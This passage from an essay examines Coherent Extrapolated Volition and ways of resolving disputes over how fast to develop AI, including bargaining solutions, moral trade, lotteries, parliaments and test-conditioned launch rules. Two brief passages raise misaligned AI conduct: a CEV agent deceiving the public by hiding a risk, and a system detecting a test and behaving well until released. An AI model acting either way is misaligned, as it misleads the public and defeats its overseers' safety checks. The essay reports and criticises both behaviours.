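Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky gives less weight to his rules about how much agreement the AI needs. He had come to think that they might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, because people would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. He therefore treats the rules as features of a world that might be pleasant to live in, and would include them in the starting design only if they don't cause that problem. The starting design has the more limited purpose of asking humanity what should come next, and the answer might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. So the rule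 that prevention needs less agreement is a tentative suggestion, although it is often the part of CEV that matters most to a dispute about speed.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, says more about what to do when people's extrapolated wishes conflict. If they conflict only on some questions, the AI should not act on those questions. It should stop a machine from turning everyone into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to stop the machine, but it should let people choose their own pizza toppings. If the wishes conflict on everything, the designers have probably picked a silly definition of what people want and should rethink it. The article warns against revising the definition a dozen times, since the version finally accepted would probably be the first one whose flaws nobody could see.

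Sometimes the AI has to do one thing for everybody. Arbital compares this to fetching one kind of juice for two people. If no juice pleases both, the helper should look for one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who wins. A coin toss would be a poor way to choose a launch date. In the earlier example with a 60% risk, people with ten years left to live want to wait two years, and someone with an impersonal view wants to wait 41 years. Tossing a coin between those dates gives the first group a 22% chance of reaching a safe launch and humanity a 73% chance. A fixed delay of 11 years raises those chances to 27% and 79%, so both sides would prefer it to the coin toss.

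### Strong minorities and selfish majorities

Weighting wishes by their strength lets a minority that cares a great deal about animals protect them from an indifferent majority. It can also help people who want others to suffer. Arbital reports an objection from Thomas Cederborg, which Yudkowsky accepted in 2023. It applies to a bargaining scheme that makes a random person dictator if the parties can't agree. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, who value a good future at 1 and this hell at −100. The fallback is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. The 1% could demand control of all resources in return for doing no harm, and the others would be slightly better off accepting.

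A majority could also turn out to be selfish even after reflection. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80% of people would let anyone with a computer create conscious minds and torture them. In 2004 he proposed appointing a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and stop the AI but not edit the outcome. He refused to write a list of rights into the design because he expected to get several of them wrong.

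Arbital's proposal instead gives a veto to the extrapolated will of those who contributed to the project. If they reject the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wills that would ignore everyone else if they held unchecked power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down. This makes a disaster less likely, but it gives the contributors more say than anyone else.

### The speed question after extrapolation

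Extrapolation works well for groups A, B and C, who agree on how good each outcome is and disagree only about the risks. Suppose the AI has convincing evidence that the risk of catastrophe is 40% today and would be 15% after ten years of safety work. With the original values, launching now is worth 0.60, delaying 0.77 and never launching 0.30. All three would choose the delay if they knew what the AI knows, so the AI doesn't need a voting rule to combine their wishes.

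But "knowing what the AI knows" has a less clear meaning when the AI is uncertain too. One way to extrapolate people's preferences is to give them the AI's evidence and let them interpret it from their own starting estimates. A and B start with very different estimates, so unless the evidence were strong, A would still want to launch and B would still want to wait.

The designers could instead have everyone adopt the AI's own probabilities. A and B would then agree, but only because the AI's prior had replaced theirs. That may be sensible if the AI is a better forecaster, but calling it "more knowledge" hides the fact that it is a choice about whose judgement to trust.

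People's attitudes to risk can also stay the same after extrapolation. Someone who opposes any launch with less than a 90% chance of success could accept the AI's forecast that a delayed launch has an 85% chance, and still prefer never to launch. Reflection might make her bolder or her neighbours more cautious, and the four conditions don't determine which.

More knowledge doesn't reconcile the old and the young either. In the earlier example, people with different numbers of years left agree on every fact but want different delays. Making them all more generous could increase the difference between the delays they want. Suppose that, after reflection, each group would give up a tenth of its best chance of reaching a safe launch for the sake of later generations.

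| Expected years left | Delay that is best for the group itself | Longest delay it would accept after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 40 | 11 years | 21 years |
| 60 | 14 years | 28 years |

Everyone has become equally unselfish, and the difference between the oldest and youngest groups has grown from 12 years to 22. An old person loses a tenth of her chances in a few years, while a young person can wait much longer before losing the same share.

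They would agree if reflection led them all to count everyone's interests equally and they also agreed on who "everyone" is. They would all choose about eight years if it means people alive now and the three groups are the same size, but 41 years if it means everyone who might ever live.

### Whether leaving options open is neutral

When people's wishes conflict about something this important, the natural advice is to wait. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that where reflection could lead to several stable outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable avenues open and "not try to decide itself". For many questions, waiting takes no side. A choice of constitution, for example, can usually wait another year without much harm to anyone.

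Waiting to launch a technology that might cure most diseases is different, because some people lose the option while the AI keeps it open for others. Suppose the example's three groups are equally large and humanity waits ten years to decide. By the end, 63% of the people who started with ten years left have died, compared with 22% and 15% in the other groups. In total, a third of the original population has died. The people who most wanted an early launch have gone from a third of the population to less than a fifth of the survivors, so their wishes also count for less in any later calculation.

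Someone with an impersonal view would consider this loss small, because the chance that humanity dies out from another cause during those ten years is only 1%. So whether waiting keeps options open depends on whose options count, which is one of the questions people were waiting to settle.

Launching isn't neutral either, since a launch with a 60% risk of killing everyone would probably close every option. Even people with ten years left to live do better by waiting two years than by launching immediately. So there is a good case for waiting at first to keep the options open. That case weakens for each group as the risk falls, and the groups stop benefiting from further delay at different times.

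The rule that prevention needs less agreement than steering has a similar problem. People might want to prevent a launch, but they might also want to prevent the deaths of patients who are waiting for it. Yudkowsky gives ageing and death as an example of a background rule of the present world, and says he would prefer the opposite. An AI that shared his view could describe hurrying as a way to prevent deaths.

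The agreement a ban needs also depends on its length. A ban on launching this year rules out a narrow range of futures, so it would need little agreement. If the same minority could renew it every year, they could impose a 40-year delay, which would have needed far more agreement as a single proposal.

An AI carrying out CEV might avoid the dilemma by keeping people alive while they decide. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the larger decisions to them. If the AI could cut death rates by 90%, about 10% of the oldest group would die during a ten-year wait, instead of 63%. Most of the conflict between the groups would then be much less urgent. But such an AI is roughly the technology whose launch date is in dispute, so it can't help people decide how long to wait for it.

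### The problem of order

CEV has the same difficulty with speed. Someone has to choose how fast to develop AI before any AI exists that could compute humanity's extrapolated will. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt at smarter-than-human AI. It recommends starting with a system that carries out a limited task and gets humanity out of immediate danger, and treating CEV as a goal the developers could agree on for their second AI. By then, people would already have lived or died under some rate of progress. CEV extrapolates only the people alive when it runs, so the chosen speed would also have helped determine whose will it follows.

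Yudkowsky warns against people trying to do the extrapolation themselves in the meantime. He argues that a person trying to help a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere in each other's lives. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a politician can't claim to be following that person's volition. A government could therefore publish the best evidence on AI risk and ask people what they want once they have read it, but it couldn't reasonably impose a 40-year delay because it believes a wiser public would have asked for one.

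Kazeev and Phan point out that a CEV agent would deceive people if it concluded that idealised people would approve of some benevolent deception. An AI advising on how fast to progress might then hide a risk to keep the public calm. They would forbid such deception whatever humanity's extrapolated will turned out to be. They also observe that the idea of extrapolation already includes accuracy and competence, and that people can test an AI for these qualities today but can't test its account of what humanity would want.

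Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommend dealing with speed separately. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online companion to the book, they tell world leaders to distinguish "should we rush to build superintelligence?" from "what should we do with it if we could build it safely?", and to answer only the first for now. They still like CEV as an answer to the second. But they believe that anyone who builds superintelligence soon will kill everybody, whatever the builder's goals, and that people who disagree about religion and justice can still agree to avoid that. They also think that treating superintelligence as a prize encourages countries to race for it.

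This is good advice if the risk is as high as they think. Suppose the risk in the example is 95% and falls by 10% a year. People with 10, 40 and 60 years left would want to wait about 6, 16 and 19 years, and someone with an impersonal view would want to wait about 46. They could all support a ban today and wait six years before arguing about when to end it.

At A's estimate of 5%, the two questions are harder to separate. All three groups of living people would want to launch immediately, while someone who counted future generations equally would wait about 16 years. Whether humanity should rush then depends on whose lives the AI is supposed to serve. Yudkowsky and Soares can leave values out of the decision only because they are confident about the facts, and A disputes that confidence.

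### Agreeing on the method in advance

People could still agree now to use CEV later. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experimental method. Neither would let the other program their preferred figure into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Arbital concedes that agreement is easier while nobody knows what the answer will be.

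Such an agreement can be spurious unanimity. Yudkowsky imagines a group of unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give to an atheist who was building a superintelligence. They can't expect him to follow the Qur'an, so they would tell him to extrapolate everyone's volition, and then take the same advice themselves. They expect the whole world to come to accept Islam, and he doesn't. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a story in which fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share one extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's version they agree only on the method, and their predictions about its result can't both be right.

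They may also have a better reason to agree, which is to avoid fighting over the AI. That reason is sound for both sides, whoever is right about religion. It explains why they would sign the agreement, but perhaps not why the disappointed side would keep to it once the AI had given its answer.

The parties would also have to agree on how much weight to give each person. Arbital favours equal weights for all living people because this is an obvious rule to settle on. A commenter on the page replies that several rules are obvious, such as weighting people by their present influence or including the dead. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of AI researchers, investors and regulators, who are among those most able to wreck the agreement.

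### Reasons to expect people's values to converge

Yudkowsky suggests that extrapolation could bring people closer by resolving disagreements that come from different beliefs about simple facts, bad reasoning, or impulses people would rather not have. He also thinks that good will combines more easily than hatred. Hostile groups want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men wished everyone well.

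Past changes in moral opinion may offer some support for convergence. In Forethought's essay on the subject, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite the World Values Survey, which finds that societies move toward secular values and self-expression as they become richer. Most countries now at least pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. Slow progress on the remaining moral questions might only mean that they are too hard for human brains, in which case superintelligent advisers could help.

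The strongest reason to expect convergence would be moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If there are moral facts, people who reason well enough should come to agree on them, just as competent mathematicians accept the same proofs. CEV doesn't depend on moral realism. Yudkowsky says that if some moral argument would persuade any open-minded person, extrapolating people's preferences will reveal it, but he doesn't expect such an argument to exist.

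Moral realism may not be enough even if it is true. Forethought argues that the correct morality would probably seem strange to most people, so they might believe it without wanting to act on it. If moral beliefs always motivate people, some may prefer not to learn the truth, much as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. An AI extrapolating their wishes could model them as having learned it anyway. But under the third condition, the AI models them as more like the people they wish they were, and many people don't wish to be perfectly moral.

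### Reasons to expect them to diverge

Forethought argues that people have practical reasons to share their neighbours' opinions, so their present agreement may reflect more than the general usefulness of goods such as health and wealth. For example, the Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If an extrapolation removed such pressures, the disagreements they suppressed might return.

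Forethought also doubts that history shows a reliable trend toward the truth. People with modern values will think that values have improved, and the trend might have been different if the other side had won the Second World War or the Cold War. Whether values have improved is also open to dispute, since a utilitarian who thinks it good to create happy lives could regard the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss.

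Longer reflection could drive people's views further apart. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres can end up at most 20 metres apart, but if they each walk 100 miles, they could end up 200 miles apart. Forethought suggests that people have done so little moral reflection that the present closeness of their views is little evidence of where they would end up after much more. Advanced technology could also let people alter their minds or consult advisers with very different personalities, which would give their views more ways to diverge.

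Two people who both became utilitarians might still disagree about what to do. Forethought points out that they would need to decide what wellbeing is, which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If there are no moral facts, there is little reason for them to pick the same answers from so many possibilities. They would also have to choose how to reflect, for example how much weight to give their first intuitions. Under CEV, the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish it to, but people may have different wishes about that too.

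Forethought asks whether people would agree on nearly the best possible future, which is much harder than agreeing on a launch date. People who disagree about the distant future can still agree about speed. The two utilitarians, for example, could disagree about the ideal brain and still want the same number of years of safety work.

But it might if people expected to dislike the future that a launch would bring. If the risk is 40% today and 15% after ten years, a delay is worth 0.77 to someone who values a safe launch at 1. If she thought that other people's values would shape the result and reduce the worth of a safe launch to less than about 0.39, a delay would be worth less than 0.30 to her, and she would prefer never launching, even if her view of the danger hadn't changed.

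### Disagreement as a permanent condition

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption that reflection normally leads people to converge, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They argue that people can likewise give up the assumption of convergence and still have a workable approach to AI safety, one that starts from how people who disagree can live together.

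Leibo and colleagues regard CEV as a form of "mistake theory", which explains disagreement as the product of ignorance, bias or bad reasoning. They think many disputes instead come from incompatible interests and ways of life. For example, some people think it is fair to divide things equally, while others would reward effort or give more to those in need. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that more education and time to think don't remove such differences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and aims to help many actors pursue their different goals.

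Defenders of CEV can reply that CEV doesn't assume convergence. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and says the AI shouldn't force an answer if so. Defenders can add that the studies of persistent disagreement involve ordinary people with a little more information, not people who have had centuries to reflect. If they are right, the disagreement doesn't refute CEV, but they still can't point to any population that has reflected for centuries and agreed.

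This reply doesn't answer a further objection from Leibo and colleagues. Even a cautious version of CEV puts people's idealised wishes above their actual ones, which they fear could become an excuse for coercion. Yudkowsky says that CEV has no moral authority and that nobody has to change an opinion because of it. But a superintelligence acting on CEV could change the world without changing anyone's opinion. Forethought suspects that many people would see their idealised selves as alien and refuse to follow them, and compares persuading these people to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

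Even if people's preferences converged on a goal such as preventing extinction, that might achieve little. Leibo and colleagues observe that many people in AI alignment use this goal as a slogan, but that making it concrete raises questions about which sacrifices are acceptable, who should make them and which parts of human life must survive. Some cultures put sacred values above survival. Countries that agreed on all of this could still each leave the expensive work to the others.

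Their own solution is to let communities shape the AI systems they use and to spread authority among many institutions. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' similar proposal, it doesn't settle the pace of AI development, which is the same for every community. Whether the axiom is true makes little difference to that decision today, because even if a thousand years of reflection would lead everyone to agree, people have to choose a pace before they have done that reflecting.

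### Which disputes extrapolation can settle

People may continue to disagree about how fast to progress because their values have not converged, or because they share the same values but still disagree about what to do. Extrapolation affects the main disputes in different ways.

| What people disagree about | Do they share the same values? | Likely effect of more knowledge and reflection |
|---|---|---|
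| What ten years of safety work would achieve | Yes | Ends the dispute if good evidence exists |
| How to read the same evidence, given different priors | Yes | Ends it only if the evidence is strong enough |
| How large a gamble to accept | They rank the outcomes alike | Uncertain |
| How long the old and the young should wait | Only in form, since each wants to reach a safe launch | Could widen the gap |
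| Whether possible future people count | No | Uncertain |
| What a good future would contain | No | Could widen the gap |

The arguments about utilitarians and long walks concern values that fail to converge. CEV's instruction to leave such matters alone is reasonable when people can choose for themselves, as with pizza toppings. But it doesn't resolve a disagreement over a launch date, because everyone has to share the same one.

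Those arguments don't apply to disputes between people who already share values. Moral realism wouldn't settle such disputes either, because someone who knew the whole truth about morality would still need a forecast of what safety work can do. Leibo and colleagues do challenge convergence on facts, arguing that communities have different standards of evidence. Few people would apply that claim to whether an AI system passed a test, but it is more plausible for a catastrophe that has never happened and nobody can test directly.

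The problem of order applies to every row, and it is most serious where extrapolation would otherwise work best. An AI that understood the risks could quickly show B and C which of them was right about ten years of safety work, but they need to know before anyone builds that AI.

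## Acting on the disagreement that remains

People who have stopped trying to persuade one another can still make a deal. In the example with a 60% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, suppose two equally large groups care only about living to see a safe launch. The older group expects to live another 10 years and wants to launch after about two years. The younger group expects to live another 60 years and wants to launch after about 14.

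### Bargaining over a launch date

The mathematician John Nash published the standard theory of such negotiations in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). As Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes it, two parties face a set of possible agreements, each worth a certain utility to each party, and a "status quo" that applies if they fail to agree. Economists usually call what the parties get in that case the disagreement point. If an agreement gives the parties $u_1$ and $u_2$, and failure would give them $d_1$ and $d_2$, the Nash solution is the agreement that maximises

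$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$$

among those that leave neither party worse off than failure would.

Nash derived this formula from four conditions. The parties should not settle for one agreement if another is better for both. Parties in identical positions should get the same. Measuring someone's utility in different units should not change the outcome. Removing an option that the parties would have rejected should not change it either. Roth proved that the first condition can be replaced by individual rationality, which means roughly that each party must gain by agreeing.

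In the example, each group's utility is its chance of reaching a safe launch. The formula gives these results for three different disagreement points.

| If talks fail | Older group would get | Younger group would get | Agreed delay | Older group gets | Younger group gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone launches at once | 40% | 40% | 2.5 years | 41% | 51% |
| Nobody ever launches | 0% | 0% | 5 years | 39% | 58% |
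| A ban lasts 30 years | 5% | 59% | 10.5 years | 28% | 66% |

The groups' ages, forecasts and values are the same in every row, so the eight-year difference between the first and last agreements comes entirely from what would happen without an agreement. A utilitarian who added up the two groups' chances would choose about six years in all three cases.

Each side therefore has a reason to change the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, before talks begin. Suppose the groups expect that nobody will launch without an agreement, and are about to settle on a five-year delay. The older group would do slightly better if someone launched immediately, and the younger group would do slightly better under a 30-year ban, so each could carry out its threat without making itself worse off. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's bargaining theory to include threats. A company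 that keeps building during negotiations and a government that drafts a ban may have other motives, but both improve their side's bargaining position.

Even with a fixed disagreement point, the parties must agree on which bargaining solution to use before they can use the theory to set a date. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that different conditions from Nash's lead to a different unique solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. If the alternative is that nobody ever launches, their solution is nearly six years instead of five.

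The timing of the talks also matters. Forethought points out that many people's wants are cheap to satisfy up to a point. If people bargained today, they might get most of what they want by securing ordinary comforts. Once they were enormously rich, they would already have those comforts and would compete for everything else.

A negotiator also can't infer people's positions from their ages, because two 30-year-olds with the same forecast could disagree about when superintelligence should arrive. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, note that people who care a lot about their own long-term survival may want it early enough to save them. But those who place little value on distant years might want to postpone it until they are about to die, because its arrival could bring a short period of greater danger.

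### When bargaining rewards a wish to hurt others

The older and younger groups want different dates, but neither wants the other to suffer. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, considers what happens when some parties do want others to suffer. In the version of CEV he examines, each person has a delegate in a parliament that votes on what AI to build next. The delegates must negotiate as though a lottery will pick the winning vote, although the real count works differently. Without that rule, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

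The rule gives a few fanatics great power. Suppose they want an AI that punishes heretics as severely as possible, but would accept a milder punishment if it were more likely. The heretics' delegates have to act as if each vote for the worst punishment adds to the chance that it happens, so most of them agree to vote for the milder one. Even the milder punishment could be horrific, as long as the AI could inflict a much worse one.

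The share of fanatics needed depends on how bad the worst outcome can be. In the earlier example, 1% of people threatened everyone else with a hell 100 times as bad as a good future was good. If fanatics are a fraction $f$ of the population, that ratio must exceed $(1-f)/f$, which is about a million when one person in a million is a fanatic.

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* offers some reassurance about $f$. Its best guess is that the vast majority of people, including those we would call bad actors, would want a world of flourishing and happy beings after extrapolation. If that is right, and there is also some limit on how heavily one terrible outcome can count, the remaining fanatics could extract very little. Without such a limit, their small number wouldn't protect anyone else.

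Yudkowsky accepted this objection. In Arbital's article on CEV, he adds that anyone who might miss the flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to put CEV into practice.

Instead of using the lottery, designers could compare each action with a world without the AI, and allow only actions that nobody considers worse than that world. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anybody, but they could still veto actions. Among billions of people, at least one may sincerely believe that an AI that lets heretics go unpunished is worse than no AI, while the heretics will certainly veto being punished. That would leave the AI with no permitted actions. On speed, group C, which never wants a launch, would veto every date.

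Cederborg's own remedy is to limit which preferences count. The AI would ignore a preference about a particular person unless the preference expressed concern for that person's wellbeing, or that person would approve of the AI considering it. This should stop the fanatics without giving anyone special treatment. The remedy is harder to apply to a launch date, because a wish about the date affects everyone's life. If a young woman's wish to wait 14 years counts as a preference about her grandfather, the AI must ignore it unless he approves, and must ignore most other people's wishes about speed for the same reason. If it doesn't count, the remedy gives the grandfather no protection against the delay.

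### Trade between moral views

Bargaining works better when each side can concede something it doesn't care much about. When people do this to make the world better by their own standards, Forethought calls it moral trade. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering. Both then think the world has improved, although neither has changed the other's mind.

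The gains could be much larger in the distant future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisable civilisation, and a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get something close to the best future it can imagine. Such trades depend on people valuing different materials or places, wanting things at different times, or having different attitudes to risk. Forethought also thinks that superintelligent negotiators could find these trades easily, and that unbreakable contracts would remove the need for trust.

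Sometimes the parties don't have to divide anything. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could build one society whose members have plenty of both. But two groups who agree that worship matters most, and worship different gods, may find less to trade with each other than either would with an environmentalist, because views that look similar can compete for the same resources.

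Threats are the main danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he hands over his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he would probably prefer a world without her. Forethought argues that if bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, using even a small share of humanity's resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value. It isn't obvious that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented such threats, or that the system would last. A majority can also prevent worthwhile trades by banning things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

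People with different values can divide the galaxies, with utilitarians taking the distant ones and the majority keeping the Milky Way, but they all have to share one AI launch date. If the first launch kills everyone, both groups lose their shares. A patient who dies while the launch is delayed gets nothing from either share.

A launch date in the middle can still be a tolerable compromise. Launching after about six years would give the older and younger groups each 89% of their best possible chance of reaching a safe launch. The older group would lose more in a compromise with someone who takes the impersonal view and wants to wait 41 years. Launching after a little over eight years would give each of those two sides 77% of what it wants.

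### Paying people to wait

The parties can do better if one accepts the other's date in exchange for something they can divide. For example, the younger group could pay for medical research that benefits the older group during the delay. If this halved the older group's death rate, its members would have a 42% chance of reaching a safe launch after 14 years, about the same as if they had launched on their favourite date without the research. The younger group could then have its favourite date without leaving the older group worse off.

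This is an optimistic case. If the research lowered the death rate by only a fifth, it would compensate the older group for a delay of about six years. Nobody knows in advance how well the research will work, and some people will die before it produces anything. The payment would also have to be conditional on the delay. Otherwise, once the older group had the research, it would want to launch after about six years, which would give it a 50% chance, and the younger group would have paid without getting the agreed delay.

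Money might make up part of the difference. Bostrom and colleagues observe that, even without longer lives, existing people may live better if they get to enjoy the much higher living standards that could follow a good launch. A government could bring some of that wealth forward by borrowing to pay for better pensions and care. People who expect a successful launch should be willing to lend, but those who expect a catastrophe have less reason to, because they doubt that the wealth will arrive.

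If the older group secured an early launch, it would owe the younger group compensation for the extra risk. It would have to pay before the launch, because nobody could collect after a failed one.

### Betting on whose forecast is right

The two age groups agree on the facts. When parties have different forecasts, they can agree to give more influence to whoever turns out to predict better. Critch and Russell proved in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that an AI serving several parties must shift influence this way for its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would look better to one party without looking worse to another, when each judges by its own beliefs.

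Suppose party $i$ starts with weight $w_i$ and gives an observation $o$ the probability $P_i(o)$. After the AI makes that observation, the party's weight is

$$\frac{w_i\,P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)}.$$

The AI then uses each party's own beliefs, updated on the evidence, to judge how much each action would be worth to that party, and chooses the action with the highest weighted total. This rule has the same form as Millner and Heal's for people with different discount rates, with probabilities in place of discount factors. If the parties have identical beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

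Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A gives a new system a 90% chance of passing a safety test, and B gives it 30%. If the system passes, multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. If it fails, A's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.125.

Changing the weights can change the decision. Suppose that after a pass, A values launching at 0.95 and waiting at 0.88, while B values launching at 0.65 and waiting at 0.81. Waiting wins by 0.845 to 0.80 with equal weights, but launching wins by 0.875 to 0.863 with the new weights.

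If A and B have the same goals, changing the weights is a way of learning from evidence. It has the same effect as averaging their forecasts at the start and then updating the average. For the earlier pair of forecasters at 10% and 90%, the new weights would be 0.26 and 0.74, and their updated forecasts would average to 80% instead of 64%.

When the parties' interests conflict, whoever loses the bet ends up worse off. Critch and Russell imagine that Alice and Bob will share a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 units, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If their robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right, each expects 27 units, compared with 20 from sharing it. An AI that always gave their interests the same fixed weights could not offer them this deal.

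Both prefer the bet, but this is spurious unanimity, because no single forecast could justify it to both. The bet is worth taking for Alice only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and for Bob only if the chance of green is above two-thirds. Whatever the colour, the bet reduces the satisfaction the cake produces from 40 units to 30.

Critch and Russell give a practical reason to offer the bet anyway. They imagine two countries choosing between sharing one powerful AI and racing to build their own. Each is more likely to share if it expects to gain more from a shared AI that will reward it for correct predictions. A bet that wastes some of the AI's benefits could be worthwhile if it prevents a war over the AI.

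The contract works only if the countries remain willing to keep to it, as Critch and Russell acknowledge. After three independent observations like the safety test in the example, all favouring A, A's weight would be about 0.96 and B's about 0.04. B's leaders would then have almost no say over a system they had helped to build, possibly because of bad luck. They might object that it was their predecessors who signed, or that the tests measured the wrong thing. Critch and Russell assume that the parties hand over control when they create the AI, and leave for later work the more realistic case in which the parties keep some. An AI strong enough to hold B to the contract would solve this problem, but B would have to trust the contract completely before signing.

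Citizens would have a better complaint than governments. Someone who opposed her government's forecast would lose influence when it proved wrong, and so would her children. Losing a bet is normally fair because the loser chose to make it, but neither she nor her children chose this one. The rule also assumes each party knows the others' beliefs and has finished revising its own in response, so people who haven't yet compared their evidence should do so before betting.

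### Lotteries and moral parliaments

A lottery needs no common unit of welfare and no agreement about forecasts. The simplest kind picks one person at random and follows that person's preference. Each view has a chance of winning equal to the share of people who hold it, and nobody can gain by lying about what they want. No option is the default, so the method doesn't favour people who would rather do nothing.

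It is also wasteful, like the earlier coin toss over launch dates. A fair coin toss between the two groups' favourite dates would give the older group a 31% chance of reaching a safe launch and the younger group a 58% chance. Both groups would do better with any fixed date between about 5 and 8.5 years away.

A moral parliament is meant to keep the fairness of a lottery without the waste. Bostrom proposed it in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed it in 2021. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate as though a lottery would decide, which gives small delegations something to bargain with. A designer can apply the same procedure to a population by giving each group delegates in proportion to its size. Dale and Saad also favour a parliamentary approach in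 *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, which considers what it means for AI alignment if evolution has shaped our moral beliefs in ways that make them less trustworthy.

Suppose the delegates use the lottery as their disagreement point and choose the Nash solution. If the two age groups had equal numbers of delegates, they would agree on about 6.7 years. If only a fifth of the delegates represented the older group, an ordinary majority vote would impose the younger group's 14 years. The parliament would instead agree on about 11 years, giving the minority part of what it wants, provided that each delegate's gain counted equally in the Nash product.

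Delegates can achieve more when the parliament decides many questions, because each party can use its limited influence on the ones it cares about most. The older group might give way on who controls the technology in exchange for an earlier launch. However, Cederborg notes that the parliament's preferences may form a cycle if it votes on each question separately. Voting once on a complete package avoids this, but the delegates then have to foresee every question. The background lottery also brings back the problem of the fanatics, because it protects a minority by giving the other delegates a reason to accommodate its wishes, whatever they are.

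### Supermajorities and their defaults

Supermajority rules protect the default option, not minorities as such. Suppose three equally large groups expect to live another 10, 40 and 60 years, and vote each year on whether to launch. Assume no births and a constant death rate in each group. A simple majority would launch after about 11 years, when the middle group joins the oldest.

If launching required three-quarters of the votes, the youngest group could block it until year 14. By year 11 most of the oldest group would have died, so the two groups in favour would have only 57% of the vote. If waiting required three-quarters, the launch would come after about two years, as soon as the oldest group, with 30% of the vote, switched to supporting it.

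The fact that a catastrophe can't be undone can justify a high threshold for launching, but the dying patient can reply that her death can't be undone either. Expiry dates reduce the advantage of the default. For instance, a legislature could approve a pause by a simple majority but require a new vote every two years to continue it, so that one vote doesn't create a 40-year ban by accident. But a government that wants a ban that long would have to win 20 votes, while a company that wants to launch would have to win only one.

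### Leaving the decision with public institutions

All these procedures could run inside an AI. They could also run in legislatures, courts and treaty organisations, with AI systems giving advice and people keeping the power to decide.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel made an influential case for concentrating on fairness in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers need principles that people with very different moral beliefs can endorse after reflection, and that they can find these without discovering the true morality. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling went further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), arguing that AI should be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process. They reasoned that people who build powerful systems owe a justification to everyone those systems affect, and that claiming to have the correct values doesn't justify anything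 to someone who holds different ones.

This suits a decision about speed because somebody will lose whatever is decided. A losing voter can accept a launch date she thinks is wrong if she had a fair hearing, can see the reasons, and can help replace the people responsible. She can't help replace an AI that has calculated her extrapolated will. Public institutions also already exist, so using them avoids needing an advanced AI to decide when to build one.

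Institutions can also start with measures that don't depend on a date. Bostrom and colleagues look for policies, such as greater effort on safety and better ways to prevent a race, that people with many different values would have more reason to support if superintelligence were coming. In the example, doubling the yearly rate of safety progress from 10% to 20% would raise the older group's best chance from 42% to 50%, and the younger group's from 67% to 78%. It would also move their preferred dates from two and 14 years to about three and ten, narrowing the gap between them from 12 years to about seven.

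People who disagree about the risk may still be able to agree on conditions for going ahead or waiting. Suppose, as before, that A puts the present risk at 5% and B puts it at 80%. Suppose also that a safe system would pass a certain test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 2.5% of the time. After a pass, B's estimate falls to 10%, and B sees no gain in waiting. After a failure, A's estimate rises to 34%, and A prefers to wait if A still expects ten years of work to remove three-fifths of the risk.

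A thinks the system will probably pass and B thinks it will probably fail, but both can agree to a rule to launch if it passes and wait if it fails. Unlike Alice and Bob's bet, this agreement isn't spurious, because each side would want to follow the rule whatever the result. People who called in 2026 for slower development without naming a date might be able to support such a rule too.

Nobody has a test that would reveal an unsafe superintelligence 97.5% of the time, and a system that detected it was being tested might behave well until it was released. If A thought the test was too strict and B thought it was too easy, they would be repeating their original disagreement in technical terms. They would also need to appoint someone with no stake in the result to run the test.

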